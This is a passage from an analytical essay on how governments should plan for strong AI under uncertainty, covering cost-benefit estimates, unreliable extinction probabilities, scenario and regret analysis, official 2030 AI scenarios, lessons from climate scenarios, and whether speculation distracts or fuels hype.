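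This reply works if the possibilities balance exactly. With 1,000 quadrillion days at stake, though, a difference of one in 100 quadrillion between the two probabilities would be worth ten happy days, still more than the wallet. Hiller and Hasan can answer that Pascal has no evidence for such a difference. They also point out that anyone with those powers would hardly need his wallet, so the request is evidence against the mugger's claim. Someone who still finds the argument persuasive could reject the assumption that the value of more happy days has no upper limit.

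The case for preparing for strong AI can avoid this problem because it doesn't need tiny probabilities or astronomical losses, though some versions use them. In Balfour's *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a new mugger uses research on humanity's long-term potential to exploit Pascal's descendant. But Shulman and Thornley argue in *Longtermism's Limited Role* that standard cost-benefit analysis is enough to justify much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, without relying on the enormous value of the far future.

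In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) starts from the $10 million at which American government agencies typically value a life. At that rate, avoiding a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's output per head. His main example gives no weight to future generations. It assumes that AI has a 1 percent chance of causing human extinction after about a decade, that people could eliminate at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate a quarter of it. The best policy is then to spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year until the danger has passed.

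That figure depends heavily on the assumptions. By Jones's rough formula, the best amount to spend is zero if the risk is below about a third of 1 percent. He also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions, including risks from 0 to 2 percent. The best amount averaged 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of the simulations it was zero. The average isn't a recommendation, because each simulation assumes people know how large the risk is and how well spending works. A real government has to choose a budget without knowing either.

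Jones's probability is also the probability of extinction, not of strong AI. If strong AI had a one-in-ten chance of causing extinction, a threshold of a third of 1 percent for extinction would mean a threshold of about 3.3 percent for strong AI.

### Probabilities nobody can check

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments shouldn't base policy on numbers like these. They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer uses records of past accidents, but nothing like extinction by AI has happened. Astronomers can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have counted thousands of small impacts and understand the physics, but nobody has such a theory of AI. That leaves judgement, and people's judgements differ widely. Even after months of argument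 in the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 12 percent or more, and another quarter at 0.25 percent or less.

A forecaster's good track record tells us little about whether their estimates of very small probabilities are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a figure below 1 percent, even when the truth is one in a million. By one standard scoring rule, it would take about a hundred million forecasts to show that she was the worse forecaster. The same rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who says 0 percent about something that then happens, so a forecaster who is unsure has a reason to guess high.

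They also make the political argument that a government owes people an explanation for restricting what they may do, and that an expert's hunch is not an explanation. This is convincing for drastic measures such as halting AI development, but much less so for a small research budget, and they accept that cheaper policies need less justification.

In *A case for nuanced risk assessment* (2024), Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, defends forecasting by arguing that people who refuse to give numbers still make predictions, only in vaguer words. She points out that Narayanan and Kapoor do this when they say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, and she asks by how much. In December 2021, Metaculus users put the chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 at 34 percent. They raised it to 70 percent two weeks before the invasion, while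 newspapers were still publishing confident denials. This is good evidence that forecasts can help with unusual events, but weaker evidence about forecasts of extinction, because the Ukraine forecasters had fresh news every day and found out within weeks whether they were right.

Strong AI is easier to forecast than extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects because people can check them and learn who forecasts well. In 2024, Metaculus put the chance of "human-machine intelligence parity" before 2040 at 96 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor agreed with the figure but objected that the question defined parity by performance on graduate exams, which is weak evidence of whether a machine can replace workers.

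The threshold determines how much the unreliability matters. If preparing cost 0.01 units instead of 1, the threshold would be 0.05 percent, and an expert who said 1 percent and one who said 40 percent would both recommend it. If it cost 10 units, the threshold would be 50 percent and neither would. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. Such policies in effect cost nothing, so their threshold is zero. A reader replied under their essay that governments should also make sure their policies help if the risk is high, which is right because a policy can be harmless and still do far too little.

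The objection is most damaging when the threshold falls between the estimates, as it probably does for the spending Jones considers. The tournament's median estimates for the period to 2100 were 3 percent from AI experts and 0.38 percent from forecasters. Spreading them evenly over those years, which is crude, gives about 0.4 and 0.05 percent a decade. Jones's threshold of about a third of 1 percent lies between them, so under his formula a government that trusted the experts should spend money and one that trusted the forecasters should spend nothing. Officials who can't defend either estimate could look for plans that would work tolerably well whichever group was right.

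## Scenario analysis when no probability is agreed

Planners look for such plans by writing scenarios. A scenario is a coherent description of one possible future, which people use to test a decision without claiming that future will happen. The method suits deep uncertainty, in which the people involved can't agree on the probabilities, a model of how things work, or how to value the outcomes.

### How the method works

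A planner who wants to test a decision in this way can take five steps:

1. State the decision and when someone has to make it.
2. List the uncertainties that could change which option is best.
3. Combine them into a few scenarios, including one in which strong AI never arrives.
4. Work out how each option would do in every scenario.
5. Choose an option, and name the signs that would justify changing it.

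Suppose a government is deciding whether to redesign its unemployment insurance in case programs take over most office work. It would have to consider when strong AI might arrive and how quickly firms would adopt it, but it could ignore whether the machines would be conscious. The assumptions within each scenario also have to be consistent. If a program can do a clerk's job for a tenth of her wages and nobody has banned it, a scenario in which every clerk keeps her job for thirty years needs an explanation.

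Bostrom argued for including strong AI in the set of scenarios because leaving it out is a prediction, and the same reason applies to the scenario without strong AI.

The British Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) describes the third step in unusual detail. For its first set of scenarios, in 2023, the office worked with more than seventy experts. They picked five uncertainties, such as how capable AI would become, and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which made 32 combinations. They checked every outcome against every other and threw out combinations that didn't make sense, which left 13. The experts then voted for the five they found most varied and informative. The 2026 update treats job losses as a sixth uncertainty, separate from how widely people use AI.

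The office left out anything the British government might do, so officials can add a policy to each scenario and see what difference it makes. The World Economic Forum's *Here are four ways AI and talent trends could reshape jobs by 2030* (2026) has a simpler design, with four scenarios based on only two uncertainties: how far AI advances and how ready workers are for it.

People who write scenarios distinguish between possible, plausible and probable futures. A future is possible if nothing known rules it out. It is plausible if someone can also explain how it would come about, consistent with the evidence, and probable if it is more likely than not. It is possible but not plausible that a hobbyist will write a strong AI on her home computer this year, because nobody can explain how she would do it. It is plausible that a large company will build one by 2040, but experts disagree about whether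 it is probable.

Planners who decline to estimate probabilities still have to judge whether a scenario is plausible, which is hard to do without thinking about how likely it is. Detail makes this harder, because a story with names, dates and motives is easier to believe than a bare outline, even though every added detail makes it less probable.

### A worked example

Suppose the government can do nothing, monitor AI progress and prepare when that progress warrants it, or prepare fully now. The table gives the total cost of each option in billions of dollars, including any damage from strong AI. The figures are invented. The number in brackets is the option's regret, which is how much more it costs than the cheapest option in the same scenario.

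| | Strong AI never arrives | It arrives in thirty years | It arrives within five years | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparation | 0 (0) | 40 (28) | 100 (65) | 65 |
| Monitoring | 2 (2) | 12 (0) | 50 (15) | 15 |
| Full preparation | 30 (30) | 30 (18) | 35 (0) | 30 |

In the thirty-year scenario, monitoring is cheapest at 12, so doing nothing has a regret of 40 − 12 = 28. One common rule, which the government can apply without any probabilities, is to choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Here that is monitoring, which never costs more than 15 above the best option.

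If the government excludes strong AI within five years as too far-fetched, the largest regret falls from 15 to 2 for monitoring and from 65 to 28 for no preparation, and stays at 30 for full preparation. The government would still choose monitoring, but it would have much less reason to consider what it would do if strong AI arrived early.

Leaving out the five-year scenario would change the decision if the government followed a more cautious rule and chose the option that minimized its worst-case cost. It would choose full preparation if the scenario were included (35, against 50 for monitoring), but monitoring if it were left out (12, against 30 for full preparation).

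Adding a scenario can matter just as much. Suppose an adviser insists on including one in which strong AI arrives within a year, with costs of 100 under no preparation, 90 under monitoring and 50 under full preparation. Monitoring's largest regret rises to 40 while full preparation's stays at 30, so full preparation becomes the better choice. The new scenario has this effect whether its probability is 20 percent or one in a million. People who disagree about feasibility will therefore disagree about which scenarios to include, and that disagreement is harder to notice because nobody has to state a probability.

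People who assign different probabilities to strong AI can still agree on this decision. If they accept the table and want the lowest average cost, monitoring is best for anyone who gives strong AI at least a 7 percent chance overall and at most a 54 percent chance of arriving within five years. Many sceptics and enthusiasts fall within those limits.

Monitoring does well only on the assumption that officials would act on what they saw. If they ignored every warning, monitoring would be 2 units worse than doing nothing in each scenario, and full preparation would have the lowest maximum regret.

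Oddly, the regret rule can also give a different answer when someone adds an option that the government wouldn't choose. Suppose somebody proposes a crash programme that costs 10 if strong AI arrives within five years and 60 otherwise. The government wouldn't choose it, because its largest regret is 60. But it lowers the best cost in the five-year scenario from 35 to 10, which raises monitoring's largest regret to 40. Full preparation's largest regret stays at 30, so the government would switch from monitoring to full preparation, although neither has changed. Regret is probably more useful for finding a plan's weaknesses than for making the final choice.

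### Planning as the military does

In an April 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues recommend using AGI forecasts to build scenarios instead of arguing over exact dates. They point out that defence planners debate how likely a particular war is but "do not wait for consensus on those probabilities" before working out how to respond. The planners identify plausible scenarios that would have serious consequences, such as a conflict over Taiwan, and prepare for them.

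This is a good argument for drawing up plans, which costs little, but it is less help with large purchases. A defence ministry might have plans for ten wars and enough money to equip itself for two, so it needs at least a rough idea of which are more likely. It also knows that wars happen, whereas nobody has seen a machine that everyone accepts as AGI.

Sarma and colleagues recommend starting with measures that help whenever AGI arrives, such as hiring people who can test AI systems and tracking what those systems can do. The value of other policies depends on when it arrives. Strict safety rules for the next few years make most sense if AGI is close. Waiting to see how workers adjust makes sense only if AGI is not close.

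They also take seriously the harm that preparing too early can do, which is easy to overlook when people are picturing a disaster. Large companies can comply with new rules more easily than start-ups can, and nobody can count the inventions that researchers gave up on because of a bad regulation.

In January 2026 two members of Congress and a group of security experts met to discuss what the Federation of American Scientists (2026) called "no-regrets" actions on AI. Taken literally, that standard is too strict, because even monitoring has a regret of 2 in the example if strong AI never arrives. Officials who insisted on zero would reject all three options. "Small regrets" would be a more useful standard. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) come closer to it in another RAND publication, *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They advise the United States to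 avoid disaster on the way to AGI, whatever course it takes, and to keep as many options open as possible.

The right sign to watch depends on the policy. Sarma and colleagues think security measures should respond to what a machine can do in tests, because a program that helps people design pathogens is dangerous before anyone sells it. Economic policy can wait for measurable effects, such as job losses. But the government has to set up the means to respond in advance, because changes to unemployment insurance can take years to pass.

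They suggest reconsidering any plan that assumes AGI is far off once AI systems can complete software projects lasting several weeks, or once they do more than half of AI research. But they warn against letting such signs change a plan automatically, because people disagree about what a milestone means. AI systems have already passed professional exams and reached other milestones that once seemed remarkable, and none of these changed policy much by itself. This is a reason to doubt the assumption that makes monitoring look so good in the example. A government could reduce the problem by deciding in advance who must review the plan when a sign appears, and by what date, while leaving the review's conclusion open.

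The report largely assumes that investment and progress will continue, which is an important gap. Sarma and colleagues accept that a technical plateau, tighter credit or a public backlash could bring a long stagnation, but they don't develop that scenario in detail.

In the example, leaving out the scenario in which strong AI never arrives lowers full preparation's largest regret from 30 to 18, because the government no longer counts the money it would waste. Monitoring is still the better choice, with a largest regret of 15. But if monitoring cost 54 instead of 50 in the five-year scenario, its largest regret would be 19, and the government would choose full preparation only because it had left out the "never" scenario.

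### Official scenarios for 2030

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030* (Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), describes four futures, including one in which progress stops. It compares each with the history of another technology.

| Scenario | Leading AI systems in 2030 | Historical comparison |
|---|---|---|
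| Progress stalls | Do tasks that take people hours, but unreliably | Passenger aircraft, which stopped getting faster around 1960 |
| Progress slows | Do well-defined tasks that take people hours or days | Antibiotics, after the easy discoveries ran out |
| Progress continues | Do many professional computer tasks that take people a month | Computer chips under Moore's law |
| Progress accelerates | Match or surpass people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing from 2000 to 2020 |

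Hobbs and colleagues give no probabilities and say the evidence is too weak to discount any of their four scenarios. They interviewed nine experts, who mostly expected progress to slow or continue but considered a wide range of outcomes plausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adopted the four scenarios and called contingency planning across several scenarios "essential". It warned that officials could underestimate rapid progress or overreact to advances that never have much practical use.

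The last scenario amounts to strong AI in the performance sense. Hobbs and colleagues reserve "AGI" for a variant in which machines also equal people at physical work, so a reader who searched their paper for that term could conclude that strong AI plays only a small part in it. The scenarios all end in 2030, so none describes a future in which strong AI never arrives. Some of the experts expected slow progress until then but human-level machines in later decades. A pension fund planning for 2060 would have to extend the scenarios itself.

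The British scenarios, published four months later, don't include a stall. Progress slows in the slowest one, but the Government Office for Science states that AI capabilities "will continue to increase", although it says that estimating the likelihood of each scenario is outside its scope. The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* does include a new "AI winter". These bodies disagree about what is likely enough to plan for, even though the two official ones avoid giving probabilities.

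Events have so far favoured the British choice. The OECD paper used information up to October 2025, and in its first scenario capabilities stay near their level at that time. AI's mathematical results in 2026 went far beyond that level, so a stall, at least in mathematics, would have to start from a much higher one.

The fastest scenario may also have been too slow. Hobbs and colleagues start from a finding that the length of software tasks AI systems can complete with a 50 percent success rate had doubled about every seven months. For the fastest scenario, they assume that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before. This gives about sixteen doublings between October 2025 and the middle of 2030, compared with eight if every doubling took seven months.

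But the Government Office for Science reports that the length rose from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026. It therefore doubled more than seven times in 23 months, or about once every three months. This rate is based on only two data points, and success on half of a set of software tasks doesn't show that a machine could run a payroll office. Still, a planner who took the OECD's fastest scenario as the upper limit would have had to reconsider within months.

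### Economic scenarios

These reports describe what machines might do but are vaguer about wages. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) use a mathematical model to work out how wages would change. They divide all human work into small tasks and rank them by how much computing power a machine would need to do them. As computers improve, machines can do increasingly hard tasks. The eventual outcome depends on whether there is a limit to how hard human tasks are.

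If there is no limit to how complex people's tasks can be, some tasks always remain for people. In Korinek and Suh's "business-as-usual" scenario, AGI never arrives, and wages and output keep rising at about the pace of the past century. If there is a limit, machines eventually reach it and wages collapse. The model has two such scenarios, in which machines can do everything within twenty years or within five. In a fourth scenario, AI quickly takes over many office tasks but a long tail of harder ones remains, and wages collapse but later recover.

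Wages can fall before machines can do everything. Let *K* be the amount of work that all the machines could do and *L* the amount that all the workers could do, in the same units. In the simplest version of the model, workers stay scarce as long as the share of tasks that machines can do is below

*K*/(*K* + *L*).

If the machines could do nine times as much work as the workers, this share would be 90 percent. If more tasks than that are automated, the remaining tasks can't employ everyone, so some people have to compete with machines, and wages fall to the cost of having a machine do the same work. If investors then doubled the number of machines, this share would rise to about 95 percent and workers could become scarce again. Korinek and Suh call this a race between automation and the accumulation of capital.

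*The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that economic growth rises from about 2 percent a year to 18 percent in the twenty-year scenario, which cuts the time an economy takes to double from 35 years to just over four. The paper also includes a scenario based on a study by the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects only a modest boost from AI. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) calls such forecasts of output "radically assumption-sensitive".

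A government can use the model without first deciding whether human tasks have a limit. The model can't resolve that question, which is close to asking whether strong AI is feasible. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarizes the four scenarios, points out that wages may fall if automation is too fast, even if machines can never do everything. A government that waited for proof that AGI was possible before thinking about wages could therefore be unprepared for a fall that didn't require AGI.

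### Stories about the near future

*AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research and become superintelligent. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) describes a slower future, in which AI spreads through the economy over decades, as electricity did, and people stay in control of it.

The date in the title *AI 2027* is easy to misread. Kokotajlo and colleagues say that it depicts something like their mode, the most likely date, but that their medians for AGI's arrival ranged from 2028 to 2035. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 15 percent chance of arriving in 2027, 12 percent in 2028, 10 in 2029, 8 in 2030 and 6 in 2031. Her most likely year is 2027, but she sees an 85 percent chance that AGI won't arrive then, and her median is 2031. Sarma and colleagues report that Kokotajlo later moved his own estimate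 from about 2027 to about 2030.

Both works describe roughly what their writers expect, so they are nearer to forecasts than the OECD's scenarios are, but a planner can still test policies against both. One major difference between them is how far AI systems speed up AI research. A rule requiring companies to report how much of their research is automated would therefore help officials find out which account was closer to the truth. The rule would be worth having in either case, because it would be a small burden in Narayanan and Kapoor's future and could give an early warning in Kokotajlo's.

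### The climate researchers' quarrel

Climate researchers have argued for decades about whether to attach probabilities to scenarios. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published forty scenarios for greenhouse-gas emissions without saying which were more likely. In *What is 'dangerous' climate change?*, the climate scientist Schneider (2001) objected that people had to assess how likely global warming was before they could combat it. He thought that if experts didn't estimate the probabilities, people who knew less would.

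Two months later, Grubler and Nakicenovic (2001), who had worked on the scenarios, replied in *Identifying dangers in an uncertain climate* that researchers should study all the potential outcomes and "not try to guess which is likeliest to occur". Future emissions depend on what people decide, and nobody can run the century many times to see how often each outcome happens.

This reply is somewhat convincing for AI too, since progress depends partly on how much companies choose to spend. It is less convincing for feasibility, because people don't choose whether a program of manageable size could do most intellectual work. Someone can be unsure whether such a program is possible and still say roughly how likely it is.

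Schneider was right that readers would supply their own probabilities. The simplest way is to treat every scenario as equally likely, but then the probabilities depend on how the writers divided up the future. A reader who did this with the OECD's four scenarios would give the fastest one a 25 percent chance. The British office has five scenarios grouped into three technological paths, so the same reader would give its fastest scenario a 20 percent chance by counting scenarios or 33 percent by counting paths.

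A later and more damaging mistake was to call the climate scenario RCP8.5 "business as usual", as many scientists and journalists did. RCP8.5 assumed very high emissions, with coal use roughly quintupling by 2100. According to Carbon Brief's *The high-emissions ‘RCP8.5’ global warming scenario*, the scenario's creators placed it at the 90th percentile of the available scenarios without climate policy, and said that "no likelihood or preference" attached to any scenario. The percentile ranked RCP8.5 among published scenarios and did not measure the chance of such emissions. In *Emissions*, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked scientists and journalists to stop presenting a worst case as the most likely outcome.

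In April 2026 the team that prepares scenarios for the panel's next report dropped the high-emissions scenario, saying that such high emissions had "become implausible" as renewable energy got cheaper. The next month, President Trump wrote that the panel had admitted its projections were "WRONG! WRONG! WRONG!" Yandell (2026) answered in *Trump Misrepresents Climate Change Scenarios* that the change was a scheduled revision and partly reflected progress in moving away from fossil fuels.

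Yandell was right about the revision, but people who had spent years calling the scenario "business as usual" had made the accusation easier to believe. Dropping the scenario also didn't remove the danger. According to the World Climate Research Programme's *CMIP7 scenarios explainer*, warming could still exceed 4°C by 2100 in the new highest scenario. By September, Pielke (2026), a longtime critic of RCP8.5, was objecting to a new misreading in *Fool Us Once*, after a newspaper article described the new scenarios as "forecasts".

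### What AI planners can learn from it

Some AI scenarios already have names that could lead to the same mistake. Korinek and Suh call their twenty-year scenario "baseline AGI", meaning the standard case among those in which AGI arrives. Someone who sees "baseline" beside growth of 18 percent could easily think that economists expect that growth. Their name for the scenario in which AGI never arrives, "business as usual", also makes one side of the dispute sound like the default. "AGI in twenty years" and "no AGI" would be clearer. Climate modellers have made a similar change. *CMIP7 emissions scenarios out for IPCC AR7*, a forum summary of the new set, notes that it has no baseline and that the scenarios differ in how much climate policy they assume.

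Writers should also say what each scenario is for. An extreme scenario can test whether a plan would still work if things went badly, as an engineer checks a bridge against a flood she doesn't expect, but it is a poor basis for estimating a policy's average benefit. Writers who can give a rough probability, such as "less than one in ten", should do so, because readers will otherwise guess. Those who can't should explain why they included the scenario and what evidence would make them drop it.

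Planners should explain in 2026 that they are preparing for an early arrival of strong AI without predicting one. If strong AI hasn't appeared by the end of 2031, a government that used the worked example will have to drop its five-year scenario, and critics may say that the planners were wrong. The planners will have a much better answer if they have already given this explanation.

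## Whether studying an unproven possibility does good or harm

A planner who studies strong AI and turns out to be wrong has wasted some time. Critics of speculation think she may also do harm, in any of three ways:

1. People have only so much attention, so whatever they give to strong AI they take from problems that already exist.
2. When serious people discuss what a technology would do, they make its promoters' promises more believable.
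3. Forecasts attract money and talent, and so help to bring about what they predict.

These are claims about cause and effect, so evidence can count for or against them.

### Attention as a scarce resource

Nordmann called ethical concern "a scarce resource" that people shouldn't waste on incredible futures. Two years later, Nordmann and Rip tried to show that ethicists were doing this. In 2003 three researchers in Toronto had warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was falling behind the science. By 2009 the subject had its own journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports, but Nordmann and Rip complained that most of this work was too futuristic. Ethicists were worrying about devices that could read people's thoughts, while mostly overlooking the electrodes that doctors were already putting into the brains of people with Parkinson's disease. These electrodes could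 also alter patients' moods and even personalities.

This example shows that ethicists neglected something, but not that mind-reading was the reason. Some of the people who wrote about mind-reading might otherwise have written nothing about nanotechnology. Nordmann and Rip say that nanotechnology attracted far more ethical work than earlier technologies such as nuclear power, so the grand visions may have drawn new attention to it as well as diverting some. Suppose a hundred people study strong AI, as Chalmers wanted. Research on biased hiring software loses a hundred people if all of them would otherwise have worked on it, but only ten if the other ninety would have gone into finance.

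Thinking about a distant technology can also draw attention to a present problem. *The relationship between speculation and translation in Bioethics* gives the example of artificial wombs, which can't yet replace pregnancy. Imagining how doctors might use them to pressure pregnant women has helped writers criticize how doctors treat pregnant women now.

The complaint that talk of future AI risks distracts from present ones became common in 2023, after many researchers and executives signed a statement about the risk of extinction. The editors of *Nature* told people in an editorial to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

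### What alarming headlines do to readers

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI causing a catastrophe. Others read about harms that AI already causes or about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the answers. Across the experiments, participants judged how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

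In the last and largest experiment, with 4,800 Americans, people who had read about catastrophes rated the impact of present harms 0.11 points higher on a ten-point scale than the control group did, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If the complaint was right, their rating should have been lower. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the stories might have lowered the rating by 0.2 points but probably not by much more. Even after reading about catastrophes, people thought AI was more likely to cause present harms than catastrophes.

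In the second experiment, with 3,000 people in Britain and the United States, the catastrophe stories lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three experiments, so they adjusted their results to allow for effects that appear by luck. After the adjustment, the drop just missed the usual standard for statistical significance (0.051, where the limit is 0.05). The effect was probably luck, since it disappeared in a larger experiment, but the claim in the article's title is still stronger than these mixed results justify.

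A more serious limitation is that rating scales don't force anyone to choose. A participant can rate every danger ten out of ten, but a legislature has limited time, and the time it spends on extinction can't also be spent on biased software. The participants had also read only five headlines, not several years of news. The experiments are therefore good evidence about what people worry about, but provide very little evidence about what foundations fund or what legislators debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that they count against a simple account in which individuals are distracted, but leave the questions about institutions open.

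During the pandemic, attention to climate change in Britain fell much more than concern about it. Some psychologists think that people have a "finite pool of worry", so that a new danger pushes out an old one. For *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19 on UK climate change*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) asked the same 1,858 people in Britain about climate change in April 2019 and again in June 2020, during the first lockdown. Their answers to three of four questions about how serious it was didn't change significantly, and the average answer to the fourth fell by a tenth of a point on a five-point scale. But the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half, from 0.145 percent to 0.064 percent.

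Other research has reached different results. *Climate Anxiety in Perspective* cites evidence that people worry less about the climate during armed conflicts, but calls the evidence for a finite pool of worry mixed. *Cross-crisis effects of COVID-19 on air pollution risk perception and mental stress* explains that some psychologists expect the opposite, that worry about one danger spreads to others. Nordmann's complaint was mostly about what people work on and discuss, so the tweets are more relevant to it than the ratings are. The tweets give his complaint some support, though few subjects will ever crowd out others as a pandemic does.

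### Money and laws

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found little evidence that talk of extinction has had any of the effects on institutions that critics describe. If the critics are right, it should have increased investment in AI, put technology executives in charge of the policy debate, helped companies steer discussion towards the future, and led politicians to legislate for machines that don't exist. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems, and vetoed one aimed at catastrophes caused by the largest AI models. President Biden's executive order on AI dealt with bias, fraud and job losses.

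One of the seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns about existential risk, so evidence from other sources is helpful. *Regulating AI* (2026) compared reports by American states' AI committees with research papers on how people and computers interact. It found that 48 percent of the papers discussed AI pursuing its own goals or coming into conflict with human ones. None of the committee reports did, though 44 percent discussed misinformation. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that news coverage of AI's risks concentrated on tangible harms to society, such as misuse and misinformation.

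There is also evidence on the other side. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) lists signs that concern about existential risk has influenced policy, including a British summit in 2023, more than $600 million given to the Future of Life Institute, and a California bill that legislators spent time on before Newsom vetoed it. But the $600 million took money from present problems with AI only if the donors would otherwise have spent it on them, and they might have spent it on something unrelated to AI.

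Warnings of extinction may not hold the public's attention well. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work in advocacy and communications, tested messages on 1,063 people. They argue that such warnings haven't produced lasting public pressure, and that people become more concerned when they hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. The complaint about distraction is therefore weak when applied to the public or to American state governments. It could still be true of research, where a philosophy department with one post to fill has to choose between subjects.

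### Lending credibility to promises

Nordmann and Rip noticed that the most visionary promoters of nanotechnology were the first to ask for ethical debate about it. The promoters had good reason to, because when philosophers discuss who should be allowed to live for ever, they make immortality seem as if it will soon be possible.

Belsunces Gonçalves (2025), in *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence*, extends this to AGI. In what he calls deep hype, promoters promise to transform civilization at some indefinite date, which makes the promises "nearly impossible to verify" and lets them go on attracting money. Hype about a new phone, by contrast, ends when people buy the phone and find out what it does. He describes nine kinds of uncertainty that keep deep hype going, including uncertainty about what AGI is, when it will arrive and how it would earn a profit. He thinks warnings also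 keep it going, because an executive who says that his product might destroy humanity is also implying that it is extremely powerful and that the world needs responsible people like him to look after it.

Belsunces Gonçalves is right that some of the promises about AGI are too vague to check. OpenAI has said that AGI could "elevate humanity", and no result next year could show that it won't. He also cites reports that OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI by a profit of at least $100 billion, a definition that leaves out what the machine can do. But OpenAI also said in 2023 that AGI could help people discover new scientific knowledge, and by the end of 2026 its systems had done so in mathematics. His statement that AGI "remains almost entirely speculative" was out of date within about a year.

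Belsunces Gonçalves's claim about causes is harder to assess, because he analyses what promoters said but doesn't measure whether it affected investment. Swoboda and colleagues give the simpler explanation that ChatGPT impressed investors. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, and rapid progress then made people worry. Belsunces Gonçalves also counts promises of paradise and warnings of extinction as parts of the same hype, along with Sam Altman's proposals for regulation and the investor Marc Andreessen's opposition to it. If everything people say about AGI adds to the hype, nobody can use the theory to decide which kinds of discussion to avoid.

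The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi give the credibility argument some support. In two of them, reading a few headlines about AI causing a catastrophe raised people's rating of its ability to do so by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. But someone who thinks AI could do terrible damage needn't believe a company's promise that AI will make everyone rich, and may well want stricter laws. For this reason, Swoboda and colleagues think that deliberately frightening people would be a risky strategy for a company.

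Whether studying an unproven technology does good or harm depends largely on whether researchers question the promises made about it or take them for granted. An economist who works out how cheap a machine would have to be before it replaced clerks gives investors a way to check companies' claims. But an economist gives those companies free publicity by assuming that AGI will abolish scarcity and then asking what people should do with their leisure.

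### Forecasts that help themselves come true

Moore's law is the standard example of a trend that becomes, in Gordon Moore's own words, "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy". Moore, who later co-founded Intel, made the observation behind it in 1965, and by the 1990s it had become a target. Sarma and colleagues describe how the American semiconductor industry based its plans on it, so that companies, investors and governments could prepare for the same dates. A company that made equipment for chip factories could estimate what its customers would need in five years. A chipmaker that fell behind the trend expected its rivals to overtake it.

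A forecast can give engineers a target, but it can't make that target achievable. In 2000 Intel predicted that its processors would run at 10 gigahertz by 2011. Faster chips produced too much heat, and its fastest processors in 2011 ran at about 4 gigahertz. Likewise, a forecast of strong AI could bring it closer only if engineers are able to build it, and the forecast wouldn't be evidence that they can.

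If strong AI is both feasible and dangerous, bringing it closer could do great harm. In the earlier threshold example, preparing was worth 5.44 units to the government that gave strong AI a 32.2 percent chance, but 980 units would still be lost if strong AI arrived. Each percentage point added to its probability therefore adds 9.8 units to the expected loss. If publicity about the preparations raised the probability by 0.56 percentage points, it would cancel the gain from preparing.

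Worry about superintelligence seems to have helped create one of the companies now trying to build it, which is more troubling than anything critics have found about distraction. In 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* and said that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Early the next year he gave $10 million for research on making AI safe. That December he, Altman and several others announced OpenAI, partly because they feared what might happen if somebody else developed the technology first, and its backers pledged $1 billion. Nobody knows how AI would have developed without them, and Google already owned DeepMind, which had the same ambition.

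Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. Programmers warned in the 1990s that computers would fail when the year changed to 2000, and little went wrong because companies spent heavily on repairs. Sarma and colleagues point out that a shared forecast of AGI could help people coordinate safety research, or could provoke regulation that changes how the technology develops. Which effect is larger depends on who acts on the forecast. A government might therefore want to do some of its planning in secret, though this would make it harder for outsiders to find mistakes.

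### Exobiology

The palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson complained in 1964 that exobiology, the study of life beyond Earth, "has yet to demonstrate that its subject matter exists". He expected some other planets to have life because the universe has so many, but he thought people had very little chance of finding it and called the search a gamble. He wanted a sum about a tenth as large as the space programme's gamble to be spent on studying life on Earth, which was certain to teach biologists something.

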